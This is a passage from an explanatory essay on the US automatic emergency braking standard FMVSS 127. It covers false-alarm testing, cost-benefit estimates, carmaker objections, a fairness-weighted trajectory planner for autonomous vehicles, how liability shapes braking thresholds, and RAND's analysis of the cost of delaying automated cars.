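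The rule has two tests for needless braking. In one, the car drives at 50 mph over a steel plate like those used at roadworks, which some sensors mistake for an obstacle. In the other, it passes between two stopped vehicles in the neighbouring lanes. The system may not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver in either test. Consumer Reports, which tests products for buyers, wanted a limit of zero. NHTSA replied that gentle automatic braking is hard to distinguish from the slowing caused by wind and tyre friction, and is unlikely to cause a crash.

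The agency estimates that the rule will cost $354 million a year, mostly for software. About 5% of vehicles will also need a second sensor. It estimates that the benefits will be 17 to 21 times the costs. Each life saved, with injuries converted into equivalent lives, would cost $550,000 to $680,000, far below the $11.6 million at which the agency then valued a life.

NHTSA had too little data to estimate how often false alarms happen, so it assumed in its figures that the rule would not change their frequency. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, said the agency should have tried to quantify the risk. Its simulations suggested that the car must respond within 0.35 seconds in one test, where a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction. A driver following behind couldn't react that fast. Toyota argued that avoiding contact at high speeds means braking earlier,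 before it is clear what the driver ahead intends. Volkswagen made a similar point about pedestrians, who may change course on their own.

NHTSA called these objections largely speculative, because nobody had offered data showing that false alarms would increase. The carmakers' argument does follow from the ROC curve, since a car that must brake earlier on the same evidence will more often brake needlessly. NHTSA answers that the standard will push carmakers to improve the evidence their cars act on. When it replied to the carmakers in November 2024, it could point to rapid progress. In an IIHS test at 43.5 mph, the share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target on every run had risen from 10% to 56% in one model year. Two years later, announcing the proposed delay, NHTSA's administrator said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". That helps the carmakers' case a little,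 although hitting a target on a test track doesn't show that a car brakes too often on the road.

NHTSA also argued that benefits so far above the costs leave plenty of room for error. Its lower estimate of the net benefit is $5.82 billion for each year's new vehicles over their lifetimes. If an extra rear-end crash cost $50,000 on average (an invented figure), about 116,000 of them would cancel that benefit. That is about 5% of the rear-end crashes that police recorded in 2019. An increase that large looks unlikely given the crash data on recent models, but carmakers didn't tune those models to meet this standard.

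The rule's legal position is unsettled. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the Alliance challenged it in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The next month the court put the case on hold so that the new administration could review the rule, and the case was still on hold in April 2026. NHTSA's proposal of November 24, 2026 would give small manufacturers until September 2032 to comply, a year longer than large ones. Until the agency adopts the change, the original dates of 2029 and 2030 remain in force.

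### The same total, different people

A benefit-cost analysis adds up the harm to everyone, so it can't show who suffers it. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways, and the numbers below are the expected harm to each person.

| Option | Passenger | Driver behind | Cyclist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close | 1 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Brake and wait | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |

Minimising the total means passing close, and the cyclist, who gains nothing from the car's trip, takes nearly all the risk.

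Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that takes account of such differences. For each possible path, it estimates the risk to every road user as the probability of a collision times the likely harm. The harm estimate comes from US crash data and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not on a person's age or sex. The planner first sets aside any path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk, if it has an alternative. It then scores the remaining paths on comfort, progress and a weighted sum of four terms:

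- the average risk per person;
- the average difference in risk between pairs of people;
- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely;
- a discount for risks to people who are themselves responsible for them.

With equal weights on the first two terms and the others left out, passing close scores 3 + 5.3 = 8.3 in the example and waiting scores 3.3 + 1.3 = 4.7, so the car waits. Waiting raises the total risk slightly but reduces the cyclist's risk by three-quarters.

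In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the researchers compared this planner with a selfish one that minimises only the risk to its own car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, those to pedestrians and cyclists were much lower with the fair planner, and those to the car itself were similar. But there were few simulated crashes to compare, and total harm to other road users in them was about the same with both planners.

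The second term is open to what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. An option that gave all three people a risk of 8 would score 8 + 0 = 8, better than passing close, although it would make two people much worse off and help nobody. A designer can avoid the problem by giving inequality less weight than average risk, or by giving extra weight to whoever is worst off.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) later applied the same idea to training rather than to choosing among paths. It gives a learning system a cost function that includes everyone's risk and compares it with a selfish one. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also builds on the idea, proposing a planner that can switch between minimising risk from the car's perspective and from that of any other road user.

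Someone still has to choose the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues say that a social consensus among all road users should determine both the weights and the maximum acceptable risk. No such consensus exists yet, so for now companies choose. Their customers are the passengers, who have reason to prefer a car that protects them first.

### When one error gets more blame

The fourth term in that planner, the discount for responsibility, is the hardest to defend when the car makes a mistake. Geisslinger and colleagues treat the driver behind as responsible for a rear-end collision, as insurers usually do. Suppose a false alarm with a car close behind costs 40 units, 30 of which fall on the driver behind, and the planner discounts those 30 by half. The false alarm then counts as 25 units and the threshold drops from 3.9% to about 2.5%, so the car brakes needlessly more often because someone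 else will be held responsible. The simulations didn't test this term, because the simulated road users never reacted to the car.

A company can reach the same result without any ethical theory. If it pays the full cost of a miss but only a tenth of the cost of a false alarm with a car behind, its best threshold under the formula is 0.4% instead of 3.9%, even though the lower threshold is bad for everyone else.

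Medicine offers evidence that blame shifts thresholds. *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment* (Studdert and colleagues, 2005) surveyed 824 doctors in Pennsylvania, and 93% said they practised defensive medicine. Many described ordering scans that the patient didn't need. Doctors can be sued for missing a tumour but seldom are for ordering an unnecessary scan. These doctors worked in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits and were describing their own behaviour, so the share is probably lower elsewhere.

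Blame can also raise the threshold. *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports that when people judged crashes in cars controlled jointly by a human and a machine, they blamed the machine less than the driver if both had made a mistake. A carmaker may therefore escape much of the blame for an emergency brake's misses, which do harm only when the driver also fails, but not for its false alarms. That would give carmakers another reason, besides the fear of rear-end crashes, to set high thresholds.

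FMVSS 127 creates the opposite incentive, because a single contact in a test violates the standard, while false alarms outside the two test scenarios matter legally only if they amount to a safety defect. The Alliance objected that it is unfair to require more sensitive brakes and then order recalls when they brake unnecessarily. It compared the problem to early airbags, which injured people because the standard of the time required so much force. NHTSA rejected the comparison, replying that the standard never requires a false alarm, so a false alarm is an engineering failure that the carmaker must fix. It added that needless braking happens in too many ways for a fixed set of tests to catch.

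Investigating phantom braking case by case suits such a varied problem, but investigations start only after drivers have complained. A carmaker is sure to be penalized for failing a track test, while any penalty for phantom braking is uncertain and comes later. It therefore makes sense for the carmaker to tune its system for the test, unless regulators also collect and publish false-alarm rates.

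### Waiting has a cost too

A regulator that delays a safety system until it makes fewer mistakes accepts the crashes that the system would have prevented in the meantime. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017) of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, tried to estimate the harm from such a delay for automated cars. They used a model to compare policies that allow the cars on the road once they are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. They tested each policy in many possible futures, which differ in how fast people adopt the cars and how fast the cars improve.

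In nearly all of these futures, the 10% policy saved more lives in the short term, in some cases hundreds of thousands more. In the long term, it saved more lives in all of them, often over half a million more.

An invented example shows where such large numbers can come from. Suppose a country would have 10,000 road deaths a year with only human drivers, and automated cars do a fifth of the driving as soon as the law allows. Cars that are 10% safer save 200 lives a year. If they would become 75% safer in ten years anyway, allowing them now saves 2,000 lives over the decade. If experience on the road makes them 75% safer in five years instead, the total rises to 8,500. Most of the gain comes from faster learning, which a company might also achieve with supervised test cars or simulation.

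Critics also object that a regulator can't easily confirm a 10% advantage before the cars have driven a very long way, so a policy of allowing slightly safer cars could let in some that are worse. Public anger is another risk. In the invented example, if an early series of deaths led to a five-year ban just after the cars became 75% safer, the ban would lead to 7,500 deaths, more than the 2,000 that an early start prevents without faster learning. Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised Waymo's handling of the blackout, also argues that fewer deaths overall isn't enough if the cars move risk onto pedestrians or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human.

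According to Waymo's published crash record, its cars are well past the 10% mark, so the choice RAND described is less pressing for them than for a new company's cars.

The harm from delaying automatic emergency braking is still debated. In Perez (2026), *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposed two-year extension "an unnecessary delay" that endangers everyone on the road. If the technology would save 362 lives over the lifetimes of each year's new vehicles, the delay could lead to up to about 720 additional deaths over the lifetimes of the vehicles affected.

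That is an upper limit, because nearly all new cars already have some form of AEB and NHTSA expected many to meet the standard early. If half of new cars did, the figure would be about 360. It would be lower still if carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline only with brakes that often activate needlessly and cause rear-end crashes. Carmakers are best placed to judge how likely that is, because they have the records of how often their brakes activate. NHTSA has now asked for those data, and the case for extending the deadline by two years depends largely on what carmakers provide.
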